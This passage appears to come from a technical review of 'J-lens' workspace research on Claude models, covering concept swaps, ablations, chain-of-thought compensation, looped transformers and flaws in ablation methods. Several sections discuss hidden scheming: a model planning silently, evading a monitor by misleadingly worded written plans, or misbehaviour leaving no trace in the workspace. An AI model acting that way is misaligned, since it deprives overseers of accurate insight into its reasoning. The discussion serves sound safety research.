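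Many parts of the network also use these directions. In the workspace layers, the small networks that process each position amplified J-lens directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones, and certain attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. Removing a representation that feeds many computations can damage all of them, which makes it harder to remove only one ability.

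### Changing one item at a time

Before suppressing the workspace as a whole, the researchers tested whether its contents influence answers. Their main tool was the swap that turned a line ending in "fight" into one ending in "light". If V holds the two J-lens directions, c the amount of each in the activation h, and σ(c) the same amounts in reverse order, the edited activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

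In the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the hidden step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high given that a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong answer.

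Swapping "spider" for "ant" could change the answer from 8 to 6 because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model was apparently using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

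The researchers also built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. J-lens directions explained only about 10–15% of a probe's variance. Over 90 questions, the parts of the probe had very different effects.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
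|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder holds most of the variance but has little effect of its own. Most of the 28% arose because later layers converted the remainder back into J-space form, and holding the J-space fixed prevented that. A small part of a representation can therefore carry most of its influence, so even a small deletion can do harm. Later layers can also rebuild what a deletion removed, as the Sokoban network may have done with its old plans.

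Some content depends much less on the J-space. In one test the model answered four kinds of question about each of several countries, months, animals and numbers, and the researchers applied the same swap for every kind of question. The swap produced the implied answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not line up with the tokens for number words. Suppressing the workspace would spare this sort of arithmetic only under the first explanation.

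A model can do part of a calculation in its workspace and part outside it. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in steps, reaching 21 and then 42. When the researchers replaced "21" with "63", the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced "42" with "63", it became 70, which is 63 + 7. The model evidently uses the two intermediate results differently. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the workspace.

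An experiment with Spanish passages showed most clearly which tasks need the J-space and which don't. The model wasn't told what language the passages were in, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

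"Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task, including the two that the swap didn't affect. A person therefore couldn't have told from the lens which tasks would get worse if "Spanish" were removed.

In another test, information the model needed for a task appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked for it. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track roughly how long each line is. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

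Deleting a concept can also make a model more likely to mention it. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Deleting the "France" direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected the first task. On the second task, across 63 such items, deleting the implied concept made the model about five times as likely to name what it was supposed to avoid. An equally strong edit to a different concept of the same kind had a smaller effect. The model apparently used the early representation to avoid saying the word. If models similarly use a representation of deceit to avoid deceiving, deleting it could make them more deceptive, though this experiment did not test that.

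### Suppressing the workspace as a whole

For the broad ablation, the researchers first ran the model normally and recorded the ten likeliest next tokens at each position. They then ran it again, and at every position and each layer in a chosen band, they projected the ten most active J-lens directions out of the residual stream, except any that belonged to those likely tokens. Without that exception, the edit might have damaged answers simply by making the right word harder to produce. They used light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation, which covered different ranges of layers.

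The suppression procedure removes ten directions at a time from a space that typically has about 25 active, and it leaves the likely next words and the layers outside the band unchanged. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, therefore overstates the procedure when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely". What remains might be enough for some tasks, so a model that can still do a task after suppression may still be using the workspace for it.

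Intact Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-step questions correctly, but under heavy ablation its accuracy dropped almost to zero. On text resembling its training data, the ablation had much less effect on the predicted next word at most positions. Where the prediction did change, the model had often needed to infer something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model's guesses were still plausible, but they would have fit many other passages equally well.

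The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. In the table, "Held up" means Sonnet 4.5 scored at or near its intact level even under heavy ablation. "Below Haiku" means that, when ablated, it scored well below intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick the right answer to an academic or professional question | Held up |
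| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Held up |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Held up |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | Held up |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Held up |
| Two-step questions | Infer an unstated fact and use it | Below Haiku |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Below Haiku |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Below Haiku |
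| Caesar cipher | Decode text whose letters have all shifted by a fixed amount | Below Haiku |
| Summarization | Condense a text | Below Haiku |
| Translation | Put a text into another language | Below Haiku |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Below Haiku |
| GSM8K, direct | Solve a school maths problem without writing out steps | Suffered more than with steps |
| GSM8K, with steps | Solve the same problems while writing out the steps | Suffered less than without |

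Scores held up on five tasks, including MMLU, so the ablation probably did not damage the network as a whole. The model also still knew English and could follow a question.

According to the researchers, the model can still parse text, classify it and extract pieces of it, but can no longer assemble an abstract description of the context and write something that depends on it. This fits the results on the two-step questions and the examples from ordinary text. But the results in the table can be explained equally well by how the model has to answer. In all five tasks where its performance held up, it picks from options, assigns a label or takes words from a passage, while in the seven where its performance fell below Haiku's, it has to produce the answer itself.

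MMLU and TriviaQA both rely heavily on factual knowledge, but when the J-space was suppressed, accuracy held up on MMLU and collapsed on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result seems to conflict with the researchers' claim that a model can recall a fact in one step without the J-space. Perhaps many trivia questions require the model to combine several clues. Or perhaps the ablation makes it harder to produce an answer but not to recognise one in a list, as MMLU requires. Offering four possible answers to each two-step question would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, part of the collapse would be due to difficulty in producing answers rather than in reasoning.

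Some of the experiments are also better controlled than others. For the two-step questions and the ordinary text, the researchers also tested the effect of removing random directions over the medium range of layers. For the fourteen tasks, they compared the results only with those of intact Sonnet 4.5 and intact Haiku 4.5. The comparison with Haiku helps gauge how bad the loss is, but not how much of it any disturbance of the same size would cause. This limitation matters most for delicate tasks like writing a sonnet.

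A related experiment did include control disturbances, matched in size to the ablation at every position and layer. The researchers asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active J-lens directions from roughly the first third of the workspace layers. The models wrote as fluently as before but in a flat, mechanical style, while the control disturbances left the style almost unchanged. The same ablation only slightly lowered the graded quality of short stories.

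Fluency did not always survive in that experiment. Removing more directions, or removing them from later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style noticeably changed. How well a model can still use ordinary language therefore depends on the strength of the ablation and on the model, and Sonnet 4.5's results may not carry over to smaller models.

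### How much of the loss is planning?

The two-step questions, like the one about the spider, test reasoning rather than planning. Of the fourteen tasks, writing a sonnet probably comes closest to testing planning, because sonnets rhyme. The ablation spares words that are likely to come next, but a rhyme planned for eight words later usually isn't one of them, so the ablation can delete it at every position until the model has nearly reached it.

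Besides rhyme, a sonnet needs a theme, a metre and a suitable vocabulary, and the ablation may have damaged any of these. Summaries also got worse, even though they don't need to rhyme. The result is consistent with a serious loss of planning, but it doesn't measure the size of that loss.

The battery also didn't include any task in which the model had to carry out a long plan or act as an agent, choosing each action as circumstances changed. It is hard to guess how the ablation would affect such tasks. Each token position has its own small workspace, and attention lets the model retrieve what it computed at earlier positions, so a long plan doesn't have to fit into the six ideas held at one position. But the ablation applies at every position, so it would also affect the parts of the plan stored earlier.

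Practice may also affect what a model loses. The researchers suspect that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whichever computation the context calls for, and bypasses it when the computation is routine. They admit that they can't predict which kind of computation an unfamiliar task will involve. A model might still carry out a plan it had used thousands of times in training, even after an ablation that stops it from making new ones. Similarly, the researchers say that misbehaviour could become automatic enough to leave no trace in the J-space.

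The larger gap is that nobody in this study removed planning separately from the other uses of the workspace. The ablation removes the most active directions regardless of what they represent, so it removes planned rhymes as well as facts such as a botanist's nationality. The rhyme and strategy swaps each targeted one intended outcome, and the researchers also ablated the directions linked to suspicion of being tested, but these experiments measured changes in behaviour, not lost abilities. In the notation used for Sokoban, where N is performance without the capacity, heavy ablation gives a rough value of N for two-step questions but none for planning.

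Disabling the attention heads that copy J-space content between positions might be a less drastic way to suppress the workspace. The researchers disabled the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that were best at this copying. This changed the model's predicted next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads. But when they injected a concept into the J-space and asked the model whether it noticed anything, it reported the concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling random heads didn't cause a similar drop. So the copying heads strongly affect at least one use of the workspace but have little effect on ordinary prediction. Whether planning depends on them as much is an open question.

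### How good is the lens?

The J-lens has one direction per token, but many concepts take more than one token to write. For "photosynthesis", it can show only the fragment "phot". The hidden steps in the 50 two-step questions are all single tokens, so the main result, the drop to almost zero, comes from the cases that suit the lens best. On a second set of questions, where the hidden step was one to four tokens long, the lens found the step and changed the answer much less often as the number of tokens increased. Ablation with the J-lens might leave more of the reasoning intact when the hidden steps take several tokens, and a developer could mistake this limitation of the method for resilience in the model.

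The researchers tried a partial remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the model's activations just before that word in various passages and worked out what distinguished that average. The lens's performance stayed roughly constant as words got longer. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". Swapping the first fragments of the names could not produce this change. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and it needs a list of words in advance.

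The lens also treats the workspace as an unordered collection. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, the lens doesn't show how the model relates them. This is a handicap for studying plans, because "sell the house, then buy the flat" and "buy the flat, then sell the house" contain the same items, but their order may decide whether the plan works. If the model stores the order outside the J-lens directions, the ablation can delete the steps without deleting their order.

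Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed to the same collection of commentaries as Dehaene and colleagues. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory persuasive, particularly the results on arithmetic, rhyme, and the choice between repeating and switching. He considers the J-lens a noisy approximation of that memory, and expects the noise to matter more for intervening on it than for reading it.

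A small example shows why. Let the model's true direction for a concept be (1, 0), and let the lens find (0.8, 0.6), which is close but not the same. An activation of (5, 0) holds 5 units of the concept. Projecting out the lens direction gives

(5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, −2.4)

More than a third of the concept remains, and the activation now has −2.4 units of something unrelated. An experimenter could remove all of the concept by subtracting 6.25 times the lens direction instead, but that would leave −3.75 units of the unrelated component. Leaving some of the concept in place makes an ability look less dependent on it than it is, while adding the unrelated component can damage abilities that never used the concept. Nanda's point applies fairly strongly to a procedure that projects out ten directions at each position and repeats this over many layers.

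Nanda's commentary also includes an independent replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. In some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step. This would be expected if "France" and "Paris" shared a general component of Frenchness, and the model added "capital city" to it instead of reasoning in two steps. He considers this explanation unlikely for Claude, because the two swaps took effect at different depths in that model. Still, the hidden step and the answer may be less cleanly separated in other models.

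The introduction to the commentaries says that he replicated "some of our findings", but it doesn't say that he repeated the broad ablation. His results support the existence of usable intermediate directions in a second family of models. They shouldn't count as confirmation that suppressing those directions ruins summaries and sonnets while sparing MMLU performance.

Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models, so other researchers can attempt the ablation on those models, though not on Claude. A failure in a small model would be hard to interpret, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent under an ablation that Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models tolerated.

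## Can a model make up the loss by writing its steps out?

Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space and tested the model on GSM8K maths problems, most of which take several steps of arithmetic, both with and without written working. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that scores held up substantially better with written working. No other task in the ablation battery was tested both ways, so this is its only direct evidence on whether writing can compensate for a suppressed J-space.

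The researchers think that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to carry in the J-space. This is plausible because the ablation changes activations but not the text. Once the model has written "21", that token is part of the input the next time the model runs, and it enters the network below the ablated layers.

But part of the difference could come from the ablation sparing likely next words. In a written solution, an intermediate result is probably a likely next word just when the model has to produce it, so the ablation leaves it in place. In a direct answer, the model is never about to write the intermediate result, so the ablation can delete it throughout. An experimenter could test this by sparing the known intermediate results in the direct version too and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

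The two versions may also differ in difficulty. A model that has to answer at once is probably working closer to its limit, so the same damage could lower its accuracy more. An experiment could remove this difference by comparing direct answers to easy problems with step-by-step answers to harder ones, chosen so that the intact model scores equally on both.

### The same sum in one pass and on paper

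Claude Opus 4.5 can complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing out the steps. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, reach the top of the J-lens's list at different depths.

| Step | Depth in a single pass | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 17 = 21 | About 71 | First line |
| 21 × 2 = 42 | About 79 | Second line |
| 42 + 7 = 49 | The last few layers | Third line |

The researchers confirmed this order without the lens. They averaged the activations from many sums in which the first result was some other number, subtracted the average for sums in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. This changed the answer at a depth of about 71 and had no effect earlier or later. The same edit for 42 worked at a depth of about 79, and the edit for 49 worked only near the end.

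Each step uses up layers because it can't begin until the previous result is available. In 21 × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 42 appears about four-fifths of the way through the network. Models can save layers by preparing part of a step in advance. Sonnet 4.5, for example, seems to turn "× 2" into the single idea of doubling before applying it to 21. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model's answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Even so, a model will run out of layers if the chain of steps is long enough.

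Attention doesn't remove this limit, because it can retrieve a result from an earlier position only if the model computed it at an earlier layer. Information therefore moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so in a network with 50 layers, a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 50 layers in one forward pass.

Writing a token feeds a result back into the first layer. After the model writes "21", the next pass has that number in its input and can use every layer for the doubling. With L layers and T tokens written before the answer, a chain of steps can pass through up to (T + 1) × L layers. For 50 layers and 20 tokens, that is 1,050.

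Writing steps out conveys very little information at a time. A residual stream contains thousands of numbers, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Written steps preserve numbers well but may not preserve a half-formed idea for a poem.

Writing the steps out also makes each one simpler, which might matter as much as storing the results. If single additions bypass the workspace, as 4 + 17 seemed to in Sonnet 4.5, an ablated model may still do them even if it can't chain several together. An experimenter could test whether an ablated model uses its written results by changing a written "21" to "63" and letting it continue. If it then wrote 126 followed by 133, it would be using the text.

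### What written steps can and can't add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add in principle by asking which problems a transformer of fixed size could solve as the input grew longer. Assuming some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as following a set of cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. If it can write down the order of the cups after every swap, each step is the same small task, however long the series is.

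The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of possible states, which covers the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (The last two results assume small changes to how the transformer rescales its activations.)

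These results describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find. They also don't cover ablation, which leaves the number of layers unchanged. If a single step needs the workspace, an ablated model may be unable to perform that step even after writing out the earlier ones.

The ablated model could reread everything it had written, but its translations, summaries and sonnets still suffered badly in the ablation battery, perhaps because finished text doesn't contain the model's plans for the rest, such as the rhyme for a sonnet's next line. Researchers could test this by asking an ablated model to list its rhyme words before it starts the poem. If the sonnets recovered, that would be much better evidence about planning than results on GSM8K, which mainly tests multi-step reasoning.

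### How much can models do silently?

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models fairly easy competition maths problems and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. He used Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical entrant in a competition for strong school students, then found the length at which a model got half of the problems right. This length was about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, and across models it had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that rate continued, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by the autumn of 2026. Because the times are a model's estimates, the trend is more informative than the number of minutes.

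Greenblatt also tested whether models gain from extra tokens that contain no reasoning. Adding filler such as a list of numbers before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no intermediate results to read back. Some of the benefit of writing out a GSM8K solution could therefore come from the extra positions alone. Replacing the written steps with filler in an ablation experiment would show how much.

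A model can also compute something unrelated to what it is writing. Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one. In a larger set of trials, the answer to the silent calculation ranked near the top of the lens's output 95% of the time. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a subject such as citrus fruits, so its capacity for such silent work is limited.

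### When the plan is in the text

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a written chain of thought most affect the final answer. They used a reasoning model, which is trained to write at length before it answers. For each sentence, they had the model continue from that point 100 times, both with the sentence in place and with a sentence of different meaning instead. A sentence counted as important if replacing it greatly changed how often the model reached each answer.

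Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea tended to matter most. Sentences that carried out a calculation were common but usually mattered less. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero and doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. That sentence contained no calculation, but it made the right answer far more likely.

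A plan written as text can control later steps much as an internal plan does. Like an internal plan, it can also be replaced, and anyone who can edit the text can do this. Researchers can also weaken behaviors such as backtracking by steering activations, but when they replace a sentence, they can see exactly what they have changed.

How much capability a model loses when its workspace is suppressed depends on whether it can write out its steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppression lowers a model's score on useful planning from 60% to 20% when it has to act at once, and from 90% to 80% when it can write first. The loss is 40 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so the 10-point figure would understate the loss for anyone who uses the model without a chain of thought.

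For safety, though, this pair of results would be fairly good news. Someone worried about hidden scheming wants a model to lose its ability to plan silently but keep its ability to plan in writing, where a monitor can read it. Suppression would then move some planning into readable text instead of removing it. The GSM8K result makes this a reasonable hope, but the researchers compared two ways of answering and did not test whether a suppressed model starts to write down plans it used to keep internal.

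The monitor would also have to be able to trust the text. When Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out a sum while copying a sentence, the sum didn't show in the copied sentence. Its results did appear in the J-space, so suppressing that space might well disrupt them, but a routine that bypasses it could continue unseen. A model that has to write its plan down could still word it misleadingly.

### Extra steps without extra words

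Looped transformers can take more serial steps without writing anything, because they run the same layers several times before producing a token. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer network. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times, with two layers before the core and two after it. They compared these models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

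Both looped models had a workspace. When Ouro was given the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop. "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained in the next two. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. Harder problems took more loops.

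The end of an Ouro loop resembles a written line. The model is trained to predict the next token from its state at the end of every loop, and the prediction after the third loop matches the final one for 92% of tokens. The next loop has to form "Italy" again from the state it receives, because the workspace form doesn't carry over. Unlike a written line, that state is a whole vector that the user never sees.

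Wang and Reid then tested whether later loops could make up for a deletion. They removed the direction for a single concept during Ouro's second loop, and the model kept all 42 of the answers it had previously got right. When they removed the direction in all of the last three loops, it kept 71%. The later loops had evidently restored what was missing when the direction was removed only in the second loop.

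Written steps could not make up for a broader loss. When the researchers removed the ten J-lens directions that best described the model's state, again only in the second loop, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Removing the directions of ten random tokens left 87–97% of answers intact across the three models. Removing only the single direction would have wrongly suggested that the second loop's workspace hardly mattered.

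In Huginn, the effect of removing ten directions depended on timing. Removing them shortly before the output left none of 28 answers correct, but removing them a few repetitions earlier left 27 correct. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition and seems to keep recomputing its answer from it. When the researchers substituted the encoding of a different prompt, even as late as the twelfth of the 16 repetitions, the model answered the new prompt every time.

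The ordinary Qwen model kept 64% of its answers after the ten-direction ablation, compared with 97% under the control. This is independent evidence that removing several J-lens directions does specific harm. The harm was much smaller than for Sonnet 4.5 on two-step questions, but the prompts and procedures differ too much for a close comparison.

Suppressing a step in a looped model does not necessarily push the reasoning into the text, because the model may be able to rebuild the step in a later loop. Wang and Reid deleted factual concepts, not plans, so applying their result to plans is an inference. To prevent rebuilding, a developer would probably have to keep the edit in place through every remaining loop. When the researchers replaced one concept in Ouro with another, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials if they maintained the edit through the last three loops, but in only 21%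 if they stopped after the second loop. When the shorter edit failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44th by the fourth as the original answer returned to first.

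## When does an ablation score overstate or understate the cost?

In Huginn, an ablation ruined every answer or hardly any, depending on its timing. An ablation score therefore depends on how the experimenter made the edit as well as on what the deleted representation did. The score can be too high if the edit breaks things unrelated to the deleted content. It can be too low if another part of the network does the same job or the test is too short for the damage to show.

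### Damage from unnatural activations

Suppose that one number inside a network is close to 10 when a sentence is about one person and close to 12 when it is about several, and that later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". Setting the number to zero deletes this information, but it also gives the later layers a value they never received in training, so they might produce something that isn't a verb. Mean ablation sets the number to about 11, which favours neither word. Resample ablation uses the number's value from another sentence, which is often wrong for this one, and the network then assigns high probability to "are" when the sentence is about one person. All three methods delete the same information but do different amounts of extra harm.

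Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this extra harm spoofing, to distinguish it from the harm of losing the information. To reduce it, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Since a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any of them. It also does the least damage on average of any replacement chosen independently of the input, so any additional average damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is spoofing.

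They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. Resample ablation tended to do more harm than mean ablation, even though it inserts only values the network actually produces.

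These figures come from single components of a small, old model on one task, so they can't be used to correct other scores. Optimal ablation estimates how much the model relied on the deleted information, but a developer who runs a model with certain directions zeroed will see the whole drop in performance, including the part caused by spoofing.

Values that are each natural can also combine into an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved real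 models' activations away from their natural distribution.

Moving activations away from their natural values is sometimes harmless, because later layers ignore the change. But Grant and colleagues built a tiny network in which an edit meant to turn one class into another worked, for one of two inputs, only by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. The edit thus produced the intended output through a mechanism the network does not normally use. They also showed that an edit can have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another. They therefore recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts.

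Projecting out a single concept's direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, which may be a fairly normal value because most concepts are absent from most text. Removing the ten most active directions at once, over many layers, is more likely to produce a combination of values that never occurred in training. A random-direction control detects some of this damage, but it has to match the size of the change as well as the number of directions, because removing ten directions along which an activation has only small components hardly changes it.

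### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also do less damage than the deleted component's own contribution suggests. *The Hydra Effect* compared two measurements in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual prompts. The direct effect is the fall in the right answer's score when the experimenter removes a layer's contribution and holds everything else at its original value. The total effect is the fall when later layers can respond. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is only 0.3, later layers have made up the other 0.7.

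When researchers ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and some MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer did so less. Comparing the ablated layer's direct and total effects detects this compensation, because a low total effect alone could also mean that the layer did very little.

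Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. It was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of it occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before turning it into scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of the compensation to this, as a rough average. Zero ablation disturbed the stream's size most, so they suggest avoiding it or keeping the divisor fixed.

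Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation isn't a response to damage at all. On their account, some later components oppose a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, so their opposition disappears along with the signal. They write a later component's contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed), "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is negative if the component opposes it. They tested this on true-or-false judgments in four models from different families. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though they studied different components on a different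 task.

Opposition of this sort is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when the previous layer added more. But fading opposition may not explain all of the compensation after an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks down the compensation in GPT-2 XL after ten heads that retrieve information were ablated. Of the 0.97 units of score restored, 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the right answer, rather than from weaker suppression.

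The meaning of an ablation score depends on whether a later component opposes the removed signal or backs it up. Suppose a signal adds 1.0 and a standing opponent subtracts 0.7. The signal's net contribution was only 0.3, so a measured loss of 0.3 is correct. If a back-up component instead replaces 0.7 of the removed signal, the measured loss is also 0.3, but the model has kept most of the ability. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by removing the later component as well. This should produce a much larger loss if the component was a back-up, but change little if it was an opponent, because there is no longer a signal for it to oppose.

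### A second route for the same content

A network may also have two working routes for the same information from the start. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied this in small language models made of separate modules. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model must find the holder and then the holder's location, so information has to pass between the modules, normally through a shared workspace. The task tests two-step reasoning rather than planning, but it is useful because the researchers know every route.

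Two of the models had a second route added between the modules and were trained with the workspace zeroed on half of the examples, so they learned to work without it. The intact models answered 364 and 363 of 512 test questions correctly. The table gives the number of correct answers each model lost.

| Route removed | Lost when zeroed | Lost when resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 22 and 6 | 96 and 84 |
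| Second route | 1 and none (a gain of 3) | 124 and 59 |
| Both | 244 and 216 | 255 and 239 |

Zeroing both routes shows that the models need at least one of them, although zeroing either route alone makes it look unimportant. Resampling makes each route look far more important because it substitutes information from another input, which can cause errors in the receiving module. An empty workspace is less likely to cause such errors, especially if the model has been trained with one.

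The low scores correctly show that these models can work without the workspace, and the high scores show that they use it when it is available. A low score is the worrying result for someone trying to delete a dangerous ability, because it means the ability has survived.

In He and Wu's main models, which had no second route, zeroing instead overstated the cost. Accuracy on these two-step questions fell from 98% to between 21% and 27%, but a predictor that saw only the question and the answering module's own records could have scored about 46–53%. Missing information therefore explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from how these particular networks behave when the workspace is empty.

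Even an accurate ablation score doesn't show where the network computed the answer. The sending module might pass on the name "Jeff", which the receiving module then uses to look up Jeff's location. Or, if the sending module can read the locations itself, it might send the answer, "room", for the receiving module to repeat. Cutting the channel between them does equal damage in both cases.

He and Wu separate them by running the model on one input and replacing the message with one from another input. The first input places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The second gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen.

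| What the receiving module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Repeats an answer worked out by the sender | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

The test was correct in all 4,096 cases on models built to work in a known way. He and Wu also compared two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. After the transplant, one repeated the sender's answer in 511 cases, while the other looked up the answer itself in all 512. In the two-route models, the transplant moved 76 and 134 outputs to the "hospital" type of answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The transplant therefore detected a use of the workspace that zeroing had almost missed.

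The same ambiguity could arise with planning. If a workspace only carries finished plans to the output, suppressing it disconnects the planner without damaging it, and a little further training might reconnect it. Losing the planner itself would probably be harder to repair. Nobody has run a transplant test on a plan in a large language model. In the nearest attempt, He and Wu swapped the representation of a name that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct later had to look up in a table. The answer for the swapped-in name appeared in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12.

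### Short tests and long tasks

A test that accurately measures the damage to each step can still give a poor idea of the damage to a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ.

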